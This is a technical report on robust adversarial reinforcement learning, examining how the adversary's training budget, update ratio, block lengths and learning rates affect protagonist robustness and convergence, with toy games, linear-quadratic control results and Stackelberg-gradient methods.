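# Hyperparameter sensitivity in adversarial reinforcement learning and the effect of the adversary's training budget

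## How a protagonist and an adversary are trained together

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a software agent, usually the controller of a simulated robot, to keep working when conditions change. The agent, called the protagonist, learns to do a task while a second learner, the adversary, earns reward when the protagonist fails. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and its name. The paper starts from the observation that a simulator never gets friction or mass quite right, and that such an error acts on the robot like an extra force. An adversary that learns to apply the most damaging forces should therefore prepare the protagonist for many modelling errors at once.

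The adversary has its own hyperparameters, which set how fast it learns, how strongly it can disturb the protagonist, and how much of the training it gets. The trained protagonist's robustness can depend on all of them.

### Policies, returns and updates

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each environment step, it receives an observation of the current state (for a walking robot, its joint angles and velocities) and takes an action, and the simulator returns a new state and a number called the reward. Researchers count training data in these steps. A trajectory is the record of a run from start to finish.

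A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable weights, written θ. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards along a trajectory. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, write it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

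R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

A policy-gradient method improves the policy in small moves. It runs the current policy for a batch of trajectories, estimates from them the direction in which a change of weights would raise the expected return J fastest, and takes a step that way:

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

The number α is the learning rate. Training is slow if α is too small, and a single noisy batch can ruin a good policy if it is too large. Pinto and colleagues used a method related to this rule, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy's behaviour. Methods of this family need new trajectories from the current policy for every update, so each update requires more environment steps.

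Hyperparameters are settings that a person fixes before training begins, such as the learning rate, the discount factor, the size of the network and the number of trajectories per batch, whereas the network's weights are set by training. People usually choose hyperparameters by training many times with different values and keeping the best. Pinto and colleagues picked their TRPO settings by grid search, which tries every combination from lists of candidate values. Hyperparameter sensitivity is the performance that a method loses when nobody tunes its settings separately for each task.

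### The game and its objective

The protagonist's policy μ and the adversary's policy ν act in the same simulator. At every step, both players observe the state and each picks an action, and the next state depends on both actions. If the protagonist receives reward r, the adversary receives −r, so the rewards add up to zero and the game is called zero-sum.

Let R(μ, ν) stand for the protagonist's expected return when these two policies meet. The objective is

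max_μ min_ν R(μ, ν)

and it reads most easily from the inside out. Hold μ fixed. The inner minimum picks out the adversary policy that lowers this protagonist's return the most, its best response, and the return that remains is the worst-case return. The outer maximum then selects the protagonist whose worst-case return is highest. Suppose one policy has a return of 100 when nothing perturbs it (its nominal return) and 20 against its best response, while another has 85 and 60. Ordinary training prefers the first policy and the max-min objective prefers the second.

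In theory, the order of maximization and minimization makes no difference. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the standard result that a game with finitely many states and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone, where max-min equals min-max. Such a pair can be hard to find. Pinto and colleagues point out that the computation required by the standard exact approach grows exponentially with the size of the action spaces. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) adds that for neural-network policies, the return is typically neither convex nor concave in the weights, which can make the equilibrium impractical to find.

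Practical algorithms therefore replace the inner minimum with an adversary that has had a limited number of updates, which takes less computation. The adversary's training budget is the number of episodes, environment steps or updates it gets. The protagonist trains against the current adversary rather than the best response in the formula, and a poorly trained adversary may be much milder than the worst case.

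### The RARL algorithm, line by line

RARL has four counters: N_iter, N_μ, N_ν and N_traj. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw random starting weights for both policies.
2. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for N_iter rounds.
3. Freeze the adversary as the previous round left it. Then, N_μ times over, run N_traj trajectories with both players acting, keep the protagonist's actions and rewards, and update the protagonist.
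4. Freeze the protagonist with its new weights. Then, N_ν times over, run N_traj new trajectories, keep the adversary's actions and rewards, and update the adversary.
5. After the last round, return both policies.

In alternating training, one player is frozen while the other learns. The learner can treat the frozen player as part of the simulator, so each block of training is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and any standard policy optimiser will work.

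The update ratio, adversary updates per protagonist update, is N_ν divided by N_μ. The schedule also depends on the length of each block of updates. Alternating single updates and alternating blocks of a hundred both give a ratio of one, but in the second case the protagonist trains for a hundred updates in a row against a fixed adversary. Pinto and colleagues warn that a protagonist can overfit to a fixed adversary, which is why they train the adversary too.

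The order of the blocks also matters. Because the protagonist trains first, it spends the first round against an adversary with random weights, and the last adversary block has no effect on the protagonist that the algorithm returns. *UACER* (2025), a later method of the same type, updates the adversary first in each round. The order hardly matters with hundreds of short rounds, but with a handful of long ones it determines whether the final protagonist has trained against the final adversary.

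Pinto and colleagues give no values for N_μ, N_ν or N_traj, and none of the paper's experiments vary them. The README of the training code that Pinto released does not give N_μ or N_ν either, so a reader has to look for them in the scripts. For both RARL and ordinary TRPO, the paper reports 100 iterations on the easiest task, balancing a pendulum on a cart, and 500 on the others. However, it uses "iterations" both for the outer rounds and for the updates inside a block. If 500 means rounds, the protagonist had 500 × N_μ updates. Readers cannot work out from the text how many environment steps either learner used, so they cannot tell how much training was needed to produce the reported gains over ordinary training.

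Some later papers are more explicit about the update schedule. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) describes two schedules as common in RARL-type methods, with either one or several adversary updates per protagonist update. Its experiments with the second schedule used three adversary updates.

### Where the adversary can act

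In RARL the adversary applies external forces, whereas the protagonist can only drive its own joints. On the pendulum task, the adversary pushes the centre of the pendulum with a two-dimensional force. On the two-legged walker it pushes both feet, so it outputs four numbers per step. On the four-legged ant, which Pinto and colleagues added in the conference version, it pushes all four feet and outputs eight. The designer chooses where the adversary pushes, which determines the kind of failure it can discover.

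An adversary can also interfere with the protagonist's actions. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two versions, both governed by a number α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the learning rate above). In the first, the adversary takes over with probability α at each step, so at α = 0.1 it controls one step in ten on average. In the second, the simulator executes a blend of the two actions at every step, (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the protagonist's action and ā the adversary's. Tessler and colleagues compare the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant interfering force, such as extra weight on the robot. The protagonist always has an optimal deterministic policy in the takeover version, but may have to randomise to play optimally in the blended version.

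The third possibility is for the adversary to falsify what the protagonist observes without changing the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The adversary shows the protagonist a false state in place of the true state s, and the protagonist acts on it. The false state must come from a permitted set B(s), typically all states within a small distance ε of s. In their grid-world illustration, the adversary may report a neighbouring cell instead of the real one, which is enough to send an otherwise optimal agent into a trap repeatedly.

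Schott and colleagues group forces with altered actions, because both change how the environment responds, and put false observations in a separate family. A false observation does damage only if it changes the protagonist's decision, whereas a push moves the robot whatever the protagonist decides. A protagonist facing a frozen adversary that applies forces can choose its actions from the current state alone. If the frozen adversary falsifies observations instead, the current observation is not enough and past ones become useful, so Zhang and colleagues gave their protagonist a network with memory. Results about budgets from one setting may therefore not carry over to the other.

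Each kind of adversary has a perturbation limit: the largest force, the value of α, or the radius ε. Much of the literature calls this limit a budget. Schott and colleagues, for example, write "perturbation budget" for ε, and other papers say "attack budget". This limit is different from the training budget. The limit determines which perturbations are possible, and therefore what the adversary's best response is, while the training budget influences how close the adversary comes to that best response. An adversary with a tight limit and long training may find the moment in a stride when a light tap topples the robot, whereas one with a loose limit and almost no training shoves hard in arbitrary directions. Both may reduce the protagonist's return by the same amount, but the protagonist learns different things from them.

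Raising the limit on the adversary's force does not substitute for training the adversary longer. Pinto and colleagues note that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing the task. With a limit of zero, the protagonist faces the ordinary, non-robust problem.

### Counting the budget

If each update to either the protagonist or the adversary uses 4,000 environment steps, a run limited to 4 million steps allows 1,000 updates in total. With one adversary update per protagonist update, each gets 500 updates, or 2 million steps. With three adversary updates per protagonist update, the protagonist gets 250 updates, or 1 million steps, and the adversary gets the other 3 million steps.

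| Schedule | Total steps | Protagonist's steps | Adversary's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4 million | 4 million | 0 |
| One adversary update per protagonist update | 4 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Three per protagonist update, same total | 4 million | 1 million | 3 million |
| Three per protagonist update, same protagonist steps | 8 million | 2 million | 6 million |

The last two rows are both "equal budget" comparisons with the second, but a result that holds in one can reverse in the other. Holding total steps equal shows an engineer how best to divide a fixed amount of simulation. But if the protagonist with the better-trained adversary performs worse, the cause may be that it had half as much training. Holding protagonist steps equal removes that explanation and isolates the effect of the adversary's extra training, but it makes the run twice as long.

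The same ambiguity affects comparisons with ordinary training. In the example, a protagonist that alternates one-to-one with an adversary needs 8 million total steps to train for the 4 million that an ordinary agent gets. If the adversary's perturbation limit is zero, the protagonist's training is ordinary, but the adversary's blocks still use simulation steps, so under a fixed total the protagonist trains for half as long as an ordinary agent.

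RARL's training schedule, rather than the game itself, accounts for some of these environment steps. Every step yields both players' actions and rewards, but each training block uses only one player's half of that record. An algorithm that updated both players from the same trajectories could train each of them on all 4 million steps, though neither would then face a frozen opponent. Methods that store and reuse old experience also let researchers choose the number of updates per environment step. Wu and colleagues build on one of these methods, Soft Actor-Critic, and keep a separate store of experience for each player. Papers that use such methods have to report updates and steps separately so that readers can compare training budgets.

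### The settings that the adversary adds

Ordinary training already requires a learning rate, a network and a batch size. An adversary adds at least the following.

- A learning rate of its own. In *ATLA robust RL*, the code that accompanies the work of Zhang and colleagues, the two players' rates are separate options. Setting the protagonist's rate to zero trains the adversary alone, and this is how the code attacks a finished agent. The 2022 Stackelberg experiments instead gave all agents the same rate.
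- An entropy bonus, which is extra reward for keeping a policy random so that it continues to explore. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* applies one to both players, and the method of Wu and colleagues has a separate coefficient for each.
- A network. Pinto and colleagues gave both players two hidden layers of 64 units, and *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise used one structure for both. Nothing in the game requires this symmetry. Methods that also learn value estimates, as that of Wu and colleagues does, need a second set of value networks for the adversary.
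- The perturbation limit. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes tuning it until the protagonist gets enough adversarial training and can still reach its earlier performance. The limit may also change during training, which turns one number into a schedule.
- The update ratio, together with the length of the blocks.
- The starting time. RARL brings in the adversary from the first round, when the protagonist cannot yet stand up. The alternative is to let the protagonist learn the task first.
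- Resets. In RARL the adversary begins each block with the weights from its previous one. A designer could instead return it to random weights from time to time, which discards its habits along with the training that produced them.

The effects of these settings overlap. With plain gradient steps, three small adversary updates move its weights about as far as one update at three times the learning rate, but in the example above the three updates use 12,000 environment steps and the single update uses 4,000. Two runs with the same update ratio can therefore have adversaries of very different quality, and results from varying the ratio at a single learning rate may not hold at others.

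## What theory says about unequal training budgets

Replacing the exact minimum in the max-min objective with a partly trained adversary introduces an error that depends on how far the adversary falls short of a best response.

### A guarantee for a nearly optimal adversary

Write W(μ) for the worst-case return of protagonist μ, and let μ* be the protagonist with the highest W. Suppose that a training procedure takes any protagonist μ and produces an adversary a(μ) within δ of the best response:

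W(μ) ≤ R(μ, a(μ)) ≤ W(μ) + δ

The left-hand inequality holds for every adversary, since none can push the return below the minimum. Now choose the protagonist μ̂ that has the highest return against its own trained adversary. Then

W(μ̂) ≥ R(μ̂, a(μ̂)) − δ ≥ R(μ*, a(μ*)) − δ ≥ W(μ*) − δ

The first step applies the premise to μ̂. The second holds because μ̂ had the highest score, and the third because no adversary can push the return of μ* below W(μ*). The chosen protagonist's worst-case return is therefore within δ of the best possible. If the search instead selects a protagonist whose score is η below the highest, its worst-case return is within δ + η of the best possible.

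The two policies in the earlier example have worst-case returns of 20 and 60. If each adversary comes within δ = 30 of its best response, the first policy scores at most 50 and the second at least 60, so the better policy scores higher. If δ = 45, the first policy might score 65 and the second 60. Choosing the higher-scoring policy would then be a mistake that lowers the worst-case return by 40 points, which is still within the bound.

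A tighter bound uses the adversary's actual shortfall against μ, defined as e(μ) = R(μ, a(μ)) − W(μ). By the same argument, the loss is at most e(μ̂) − e(μ*). The loss is therefore zero if the adversary is equally weak against every protagonist, but it can be positive if the weakness is uneven, because picking the highest score favours protagonists whose adversaries have learned least.

RARL with short alternating blocks does not meet the premise, for two reasons. The adversary starts each block with weights that suited an earlier protagonist, and nothing bounds the δ that remains after N_ν updates. The proof also gives every candidate protagonist its own adversary, but RARL trains the protagonist for a whole block against one frozen adversary. Even a perfect response to the protagonist at the start of that block may be a poor response to the protagonist at the end. Longer adversary blocks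 help with the first problem, and shorter protagonist blocks help with the second.

A gradient method also searches only locally. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) proves a weaker, local result for an adversary that falsifies observations. If the adversary is within δ of optimal, the protagonist approaches a first-order stationary policy, where no small change of weights improves the worst case to first order. The error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of updates, so four times as many updates halve it, down to a floor that depends on the adversary's strength. The theorem assumes smooth, bounded gradients with limited noise, and an estimated value function that is locally strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl.

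Some guarantees do not include δ. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that a new policy is at least as good as the old one in the worst case if, at every state, its value under the worst perturbation of its next action is at least the old policy's worst-case value. Both values assume the optimal adversary. A half-trained adversary makes them look too high, so a harmful change can meet the condition.

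### A game with one weight per player

The effect of the adversary's budget can be worked out in full in a game where each policy is a single number. The game is an illustration and does not model any robot. The protagonist chooses θ to raise, and the adversary chooses ψ to lower,

f(θ, ψ) = 1.5θ² − 2θψ + 0.5ψ²

For a fixed θ, the adversary's best response is ψ = 2θ, where f is lowest. The worst-case return is therefore −0.5θ², so the most robust protagonist is θ = 0. At any other ψ, the adversary's shortfall relative to its best response is 0.5(ψ − 2θ)².

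Let both players use gradient steps of size 0.1. In each round the adversary takes k steps while θ stays fixed, and then the protagonist takes one:

ψ ← 0.9ψ + 0.2θ  (k times)

θ ← 1.3θ − 0.2ψ

Each adversary step shrinks the distance between ψ and 2θ by a factor of 0.9. With q = 0.9^k, a full round therefore amounts to

ψ_new = qψ + 2(1 − q)θ

θ_new = (0.9 + 0.4q)θ − 0.2qψ

In the long run, each round multiplies the distance from the solution by the size of this linear map's larger eigenvalue, so training converges only if both eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. Their product is 1.3q and their sum is 0.9 + 1.4q. Up to k = 7, they are a complex pair, each of size √(1.3q), and the players spiral. From k = 8, they are real, and the larger one rises towards 0.9 as k increases.

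| Adversary steps per round (k) | Factor on the error per round | Rounds to cut the error a hundredfold | Gradient steps, both players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | diverges | – |
| 2 | 1.03 | diverges | – |
| 3 | 0.97 | 171 | 690 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 35 | 210 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 19 | 155 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 31 | 340 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 41 | 860 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 44 | 2,200 |

With one or two adversary steps, training fails because the protagonist's update pushes θ away from zero and the adversary responds too slowly to pull it back. With very many steps, the adversary has fully responded, the protagonist's update becomes θ ← 0.9θ, and further adversary steps only use more computation. With k = 7 steps, the adversary still partly reflects its response to an earlier, larger θ, so it pulls θ towards zero more strongly than a perfect response would, much as momentum speeds up ordinary gradient descent.

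The best value, seven, is specific to this game and step size. Against a fully trained adversary, a protagonist with a step size of 0.5 would halve its error every round. The adversary's best budget therefore depends on the protagonist's step size, and tuning one while holding the other fixed can give a misleading answer.

The length of the protagonist's block matters separately from the update ratio. Suppose that the adversary responds perfectly to θ = 1, so that ψ = 2, and then stays frozen while the protagonist takes several steps. The first five steps move θ quickly towards the solution, through 0.90, 0.77, 0.60, 0.38 and 0.10. The next three overshoot it, reaching −0.28, −0.76 and −1.39, which leaves the protagonist further from the solution than at the start. Blocks of eight or more protagonist steps therefore diverge even if the adversary trains to a perfect response in every round.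 With eight protagonist steps and 56 adversary steps per round, the error grows by about a third each round, whereas with one and seven, which is the same ratio, it shrinks by a fifth.

Here, a larger adversary learning rate can replace extra adversary steps exactly. Each step of size 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap to the best response, so k such steps have the same effect as one step of size 1 − 0.9^k. A single step of size 0.52 can therefore replace seven steps of size 0.1, which reduces the gradient steps per round from eight to two. With one adversary step per round, training converges for adversary step sizes between about 0.23 and 1.70. In reinforcement learning, gradients are noisy estimates from sampled trajectories, and a large step magnifies the noise, so replacing many small steps with one large step works less well than in this calculation.

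### Separated timescales

Two players have separate timescales when one learns much faster than the other. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, analyse the ratio τ of the fast player's learning rate to the slow player's. In this report's terms, the adversary is the fast player and the protagonist is the slow one. Earlier work had mostly covered equal rates and the limit in which τ goes to infinity.

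Their main theorem applies to points where both gradients vanish and the relevant second derivatives are non-singular. Such a point is a strict local solution of the max-min problem if and only if there is a finite threshold τ* such that the point is stable for every τ above τ*. At such a solution, the adversary is at a strict local best response and the protagonist's worst-case return is at a strict local maximum. By a companion theorem, any stable point that does not solve the problem becomes unstable once τ is large enough.

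For a game with one number per player, the test reduces to checking the signs of a trace and a determinant. In the game above, it gives a threshold of 3 in the limit of very small steps. The threshold falls to about 2.3 when the protagonist's step size is 0.1 and the players alternate. Fiez and Ratliff construct a game with two numbers per player whose solution is unstable at equal rates and stable for every τ above 2. In another of their examples, a point that is not a solution is stable at equal rates but becomes unstable above 2. A run with too low a ratio can therefore miss a solution or settle on a point that is not one.

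A game does not need unequal rates if its solution is a strict local Nash equilibrium, which is stable at every ratio of the two rates when the steps are small enough. The point (0, 0) in the example is a max-min solution but not a Nash equilibrium, because the protagonist gains by moving θ in either direction if ψ stays at 0. θ = 0 is the best choice only because the adversary responds, so the speed of that response matters.

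These results describe behaviour near a solution and do not guarantee that training from random weights will reach one. The formula for τ* also uses second derivatives at the solution, which are unknown before training. Raising τ as a precaution makes some eigenvalues grow in proportion to it, so the protagonist's learning rate must fall to keep the discrete updates stable.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) quantifies the effect of unequal learning rates when gradients are noisy. The slow player's problem can have any smooth shape, while the fast player's satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, under which a small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal value, so it has no poor local optima. The condition number κ is the ratio of the game's steepest curvature to the constant in the PŁ condition. The best fixed ratio of fast to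 slow learning rates is of order κ². At higher ratios, the slow player's small steps delay progress, and the fast player's large steps amplify noise that then accumulates in the slow player. At ratios of lower order than κ², no convergence guarantee holds across the whole class of games.

The prescribed ratio is of the order of 100 when κ is 10 and 10,000 when κ is 100. The one-weight game has κ ≈ 4.2 and κ² ≈ 18, but a ratio just above 3 is enough there. A ratio large enough for every game in a class can be far larger than a particular game needs, and the theorem does not give the constant in front of κ², so the user has to find it. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) shows that the PŁ condition is not enough without the right learning rates.

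*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) gives a global guarantee for games with finitely many states and actions. Both players run ordinary policy gradients on their own observed rewards. Each updates once after every episode, so they have the same number of updates and environment steps and differ only in learning rate. To bring the slow player within ε of the best worst-case value, the theorem sets its learning rate in proportion to ε^10.5 and the fast player's in proportion to ε^6. For ε = 0.1, with rewards between −1 and 1, the fast player's rate is about 32,000 times the slow player's, ignoring constant factors. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents, so these values are not a guide to practical learning rates.

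The proof, like the δ guarantee, relies on the slow player changing so little between episodes that the fast player stays close to a best response. It assumes that each policy is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, that both players keep exploring at random, and that the game has some chance of ending at every step. The episode count is polynomial in 1/ε, the size of the game and a coefficient that measures how hard the important states are to reach.

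The guarantee covers only the slow player and holds only on average over training, meaning that a policy drawn at random from the whole run has a small expected error. RARL instead returns the last policy. *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) bounds the last iterate of plain two-timescale gradient descent-ascent, but only for problems that are convex for one player and strongly concave for the other. For non-convex problems, it bounds the smallest gradient reached so far, not the current one. When a run oscillates, which saved policy is kept can therefore matter as much as the ratio.

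Training both players in the same way can fail to converge. Daskalakis and colleagues note that two players who both switch to an exact best response in every episode can cycle forever, as can two gradient learners with the same learning rate in a simple matrix game. Training converges if one player improves its policy step by step while the other computes best responses. The unequal roles matter more here than the total amount of optimisation, since two exact best responders optimise more and can still cycle.

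Other algorithms may not need unequal rates. The extragradient method first takes a trial step for both players, then updates each with the gradient found at the trial point. It converged with one rate for both players in the small games that Daskalakis and colleagues simulated, though they could not prove that it always does. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) improves the known convergence rate for players who learn independently without seeing each other's actions. Their current policies approach equilibrium at a rate of about t^(−1/4) after t rounds, where the previous bound was slightly worse than t^(−1/9). Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many rounds, rather than more than 500 times as many. The result assumes that the players reach every state within a bounded expected time. Each learner still has fast and slow timescales,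 because the algorithm averages at two speeds when it estimates values.

Nested training, which runs an inner loop for one player inside an outer loop for the other, also has a guarantee. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) covers a wider class of games with finitely many states and actions. It bounds the number of iterations needed to reach a target error ε by a multiple of ε^(−5.5), so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 45. With stronger curvature, the bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Both theorems require suitably tuned step sizes, exploration parameters and batch sizes, set separately for each player.

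### Stability in linear-quadratic systems

The theory closest to RARL itself concerns a standard model from control engineering. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, apply RARL's alternating scheme to a linear system with quadratic costs. In its one-dimensional form, the state x changes according to

x_next = Ax + Bu + Cw

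where u is the protagonist's control and w the adversary's disturbance. The cost of each step is Qx² + R_u u² − R_w w². The protagonist minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it. The last term charges the adversary for the force it applies, so a price takes the place of a fixed perturbation limit. Each policy is a single number, K or L, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx. Every step multiplies the state by A − BK − CL, and the system is stable if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1.

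Even with exact gradients, training can fail in two ways. In the first example, A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, R_w = 2.0736, and the other two cost weights are 1. The starting policy K = −4.6 gives a multiplier of 0.63 without a disturbance, so it stabilizes the system. When the adversary trains against this policy, each unit of its gain L adds 0.15 to the multiplier, which reaches 1 at L ≈ 2.47. R_w, the penalty on the adversary's force, is too small to stop it before that point, so L grows without bound and no best response exists. Zhang, Hu and Başar found that the adversary made the system unstable even at a step size of 10⁻¹⁰. A larger adversary budget is harmful here because the extra training cannot bring the adversary closer to a best response.

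The paper's remedy is a stricter condition on the starting policy, called robust stability. Roughly, K must keep the system stable against the worst disturbance whose benefit to the adversary outweighs its penalty. Under this condition the adversary's problem has a finite optimum and a unique stabilising best response.

The second failure occurs in the same system from a starting policy, K = −6.6, that does satisfy the condition. Each player gets 100 updates per block at a step size of 0.005. The adversary converges to its best response, L ≈ −2.56. The protagonist then trains against this frozen adversary and, if the block is long enough, destabilises the system at any step size. With the paper's numbers, the multiplier approaches 1 as K rises towards −2.9, so the state decays ever more slowly. The frozen adversary keeps applying disturbances in proportion to the state, and the penalty on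 those disturbances is subtracted from the objective that the protagonist minimises. The protagonist can therefore lower its objective without limit by making the system unstable. An adversary that was still training would change its policy long before then. As in the one-weight game, a long protagonist block removes the benefit of training the adversary perfectly.

Zhang, Hu and Başar prove convergence for the schedule that avoids both failures. The protagonist starts from a robustly stable policy and takes sufficiently small steps, and the adversary trains to convergence between them. Every later protagonist is then robustly stable too, and the policy converges to the equilibrium at a rate of 1/N, where N counts only the protagonist's updates. They also prove that the adversary converges at a linear rate. Each of its updates removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so every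 extra digit of accuracy takes about the same number of updates.

In simulations of other schedules, one adversary update per protagonist update worked well from a robustly stable start, as did simultaneous updates with identical step sizes. Some schedules with several adversary updates per round, but not enough for convergence, failed from such a start. More adversary training is therefore not always safer, even in this simple model. The paper does not establish which starting policies are needed for schedules that do not train the adversary to convergence.

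The starting policy can affect the outcome even when the schedule does not. Starting from K = −4.6, which failed in the first example, the researchers first adjusted K to reduce a standard measure of how strongly the system amplifies disturbances. Once the measure fell below its critical value of 1, one-to-one updates converged quickly. Training the protagonist alone before introducing the adversary may therefore help, but only if it yields a policy with some margin against disturbances, unlike K = −4.6, which merely works when there are none.

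Learning to break an unstable system can also be easier than learning to control it, so the adversary may get far ahead of the protagonist even when both receive the same number of updates. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) starts from this difference in difficulty and states that an overly strong adversary can destabilise the system, bias the collected data and even reduce the protagonist's robustness.

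### Committing first: the Stackelberg view

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and responds. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* argues that robust training naturally has this order, since engineers fix the protagonist's policy before the environment tests it. The protagonist already leads in the max-min objective. For neural-network policies, the order can change the solution, because max-min and min-max need not be equal.

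The leader can do at least as well as at any Nash equilibrium if the follower's best response is always unique. The one-weight game is an extreme example of how much the order of moves can matter. Its max-min value is 0, but its min-max value is infinite because a protagonist that moves second can make f arbitrarily large.

Seen this way, ordinary alternating training ignores part of the protagonist's effect on the outcome. Its gradient ∂f/∂θ treats the adversary as fixed. A leader should also count how its own change will shift the response. If r(θ) is the adversary's best response, the total derivative of the protagonist's objective is

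df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + r′(θ) · ∂f/∂ψ

The slope r′(θ) can be calculated without training the adversary to convergence. At a best response the adversary's gradient is zero, and differentiating this condition gives r′ from second derivatives. For a zero-sum game with one weight per player,

r′(θ) = −(∂²f/∂θ∂ψ) / (∂²f/∂ψ²)

In the example, the mixed derivative is −2 and the adversary's own second derivative is 1, so r′ = 2. The total derivative is (3θ − 2ψ) + 2(ψ − 2θ) = −θ for any ψ. The protagonist's update becomes θ ← 0.9θ, the same as with a perfectly trained adversary. The adversary takes only one step per round, as it does in plain one-to-one updates, which diverge in this game.

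At an exact best response, ∂f/∂ψ is zero, so the correction vanishes and the total derivative equals the ordinary gradient. The correction makes up for the part of the response that the adversary has not yet learned. In the example, the correction is exact because f is quadratic. With a neural network, it extrapolates from local curvature and is reliable only if the adversary is already close to its best response.

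The substitution requires computing and inverting a matrix of second derivatives, and both steps rely on noisy estimates from sampled trajectories. For policies with n weights, the matrix takes computation of order n², so with 10,000 weights it has about 100 million entries. The paper's algorithm, Stack-PG, adds a constant λ to the diagonal so that the matrix can be inverted. As λ grows, the correction shrinks and the update approaches an ordinary policy gradient. The protagonist therefore needs fewer adversary updates, but λ is another hyperparameter that can determine whether training works. In the one-weight game with one adversary step per round, training converges for λ = 1 and diverges for λ = 2, with the boundary near 1.12.

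The full method also departs from the zero-sum game by rewarding the adversary for environments that a separately trained third agent, the oracle, can solve. This discourages the adversary from making the task impossible. The oracle trains to a local optimum in every round, so the method needs fewer adversary updates but adds a third training budget. Because the adversary no longer minimises the protagonist's return alone, the correction need not be zero when the adversary plays its best response, and extra adversary updates could not completely replace it. Later experiments with this method compare several update schedules.

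*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) uses a similar gradient for teams of agents. Its adversary is a perturbation that the algorithm can differentiate through, instead of a trained policy. The paper proposes this method because ordinary adversarial training was often unstable, and suggests that having several agents learn at once makes the instability worse. It argues that the leader's gradient smooths the optimisation.

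### Assumptions that neural networks break

Many different settings of a neural network's weights produce the same policy. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections does not change the network's behaviour. With common activation functions, some continuous changes to the weights also leave the policy unchanged, so the return is flat in those directions and the matrix of second derivatives is singular. The threshold theorem of Fiez and Ratliff requires non-singular matrices, and the Stackelberg correction must invert one. The local strong convexity in the observation-attack theorem also fails along these flat directions.

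In the setting of Daskalakis and colleagues, each player's policy is a table of action probabilities, so a player can change its behaviour in one state without affecting any other. Against a fixed opponent, every local optimum in this setting is also a global one. A neural network shares its weights between states, so learning to resist a push in one posture can weaken the response in another. A neural adversary may also stop improving at a poor local optimum, and more small updates will then not bring δ close to zero.

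The adversary may also have more than one best response. Suppose a walker falls equally easily when pushed from the left or the right. A slight change in its gait can make the adversary's best response jump from one side to the other, and r′(θ) does not exist at the jump. An adversary that has specialised in one side may need many updates to learn the other, even if it had followed the protagonist closely until then. Convergence theorems that assume a smooth best response exclude such jumps.

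With practical optimisers, the ratio of two learning rates also need not equal the ratio of the speeds at which the two policies change. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each weight's step by its recent gradients, and TRPO limits how much a policy's behaviour changes in each update. The curvature of the game shifts during training, so the best ratio may differ between a walker that cannot yet stand and the same walker once it runs. Theorems about a fixed ratio do not give the best ratio for either stage, because they cover only the neighbourhood of one solution or the worst case over a whole class of games.

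In some games, no adversary budget is large enough to guarantee that training reaches the equilibrium. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies the function θ²ω² − θω, where the protagonist adjusts θ to raise the return, the adversary adjusts ω to lower it, and both parameters lie between −2 and 2. The equilibrium is (0, 0), where the return is 0. If training starts with θω above 0.5, continuous-time gradient ascent-descent converges to the curve θω = 0.5, where the return is −0.25 and both gradients vanish. The adversary is already playing its best response there. The worst-case return is −0.25 whenever |θ| ≥ 0.25, so even a perfect adversary gives the protagonist no direction in which to improve. The stability theorems for separated timescales do not apply, because the stationary points form a continuous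 curve and the Hessian is degenerate along it.

Kamalaruban and colleagues add random noise to the updates and search for distributions over policies, which lets training leave the curve in expectation. An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, study the learning-rate ratio for players that are distributions as well as for single points. On the plateau, the protagonist needs its own exploration, which a different update ratio would not provide.

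## Experiments that vary the update ratio and schedule

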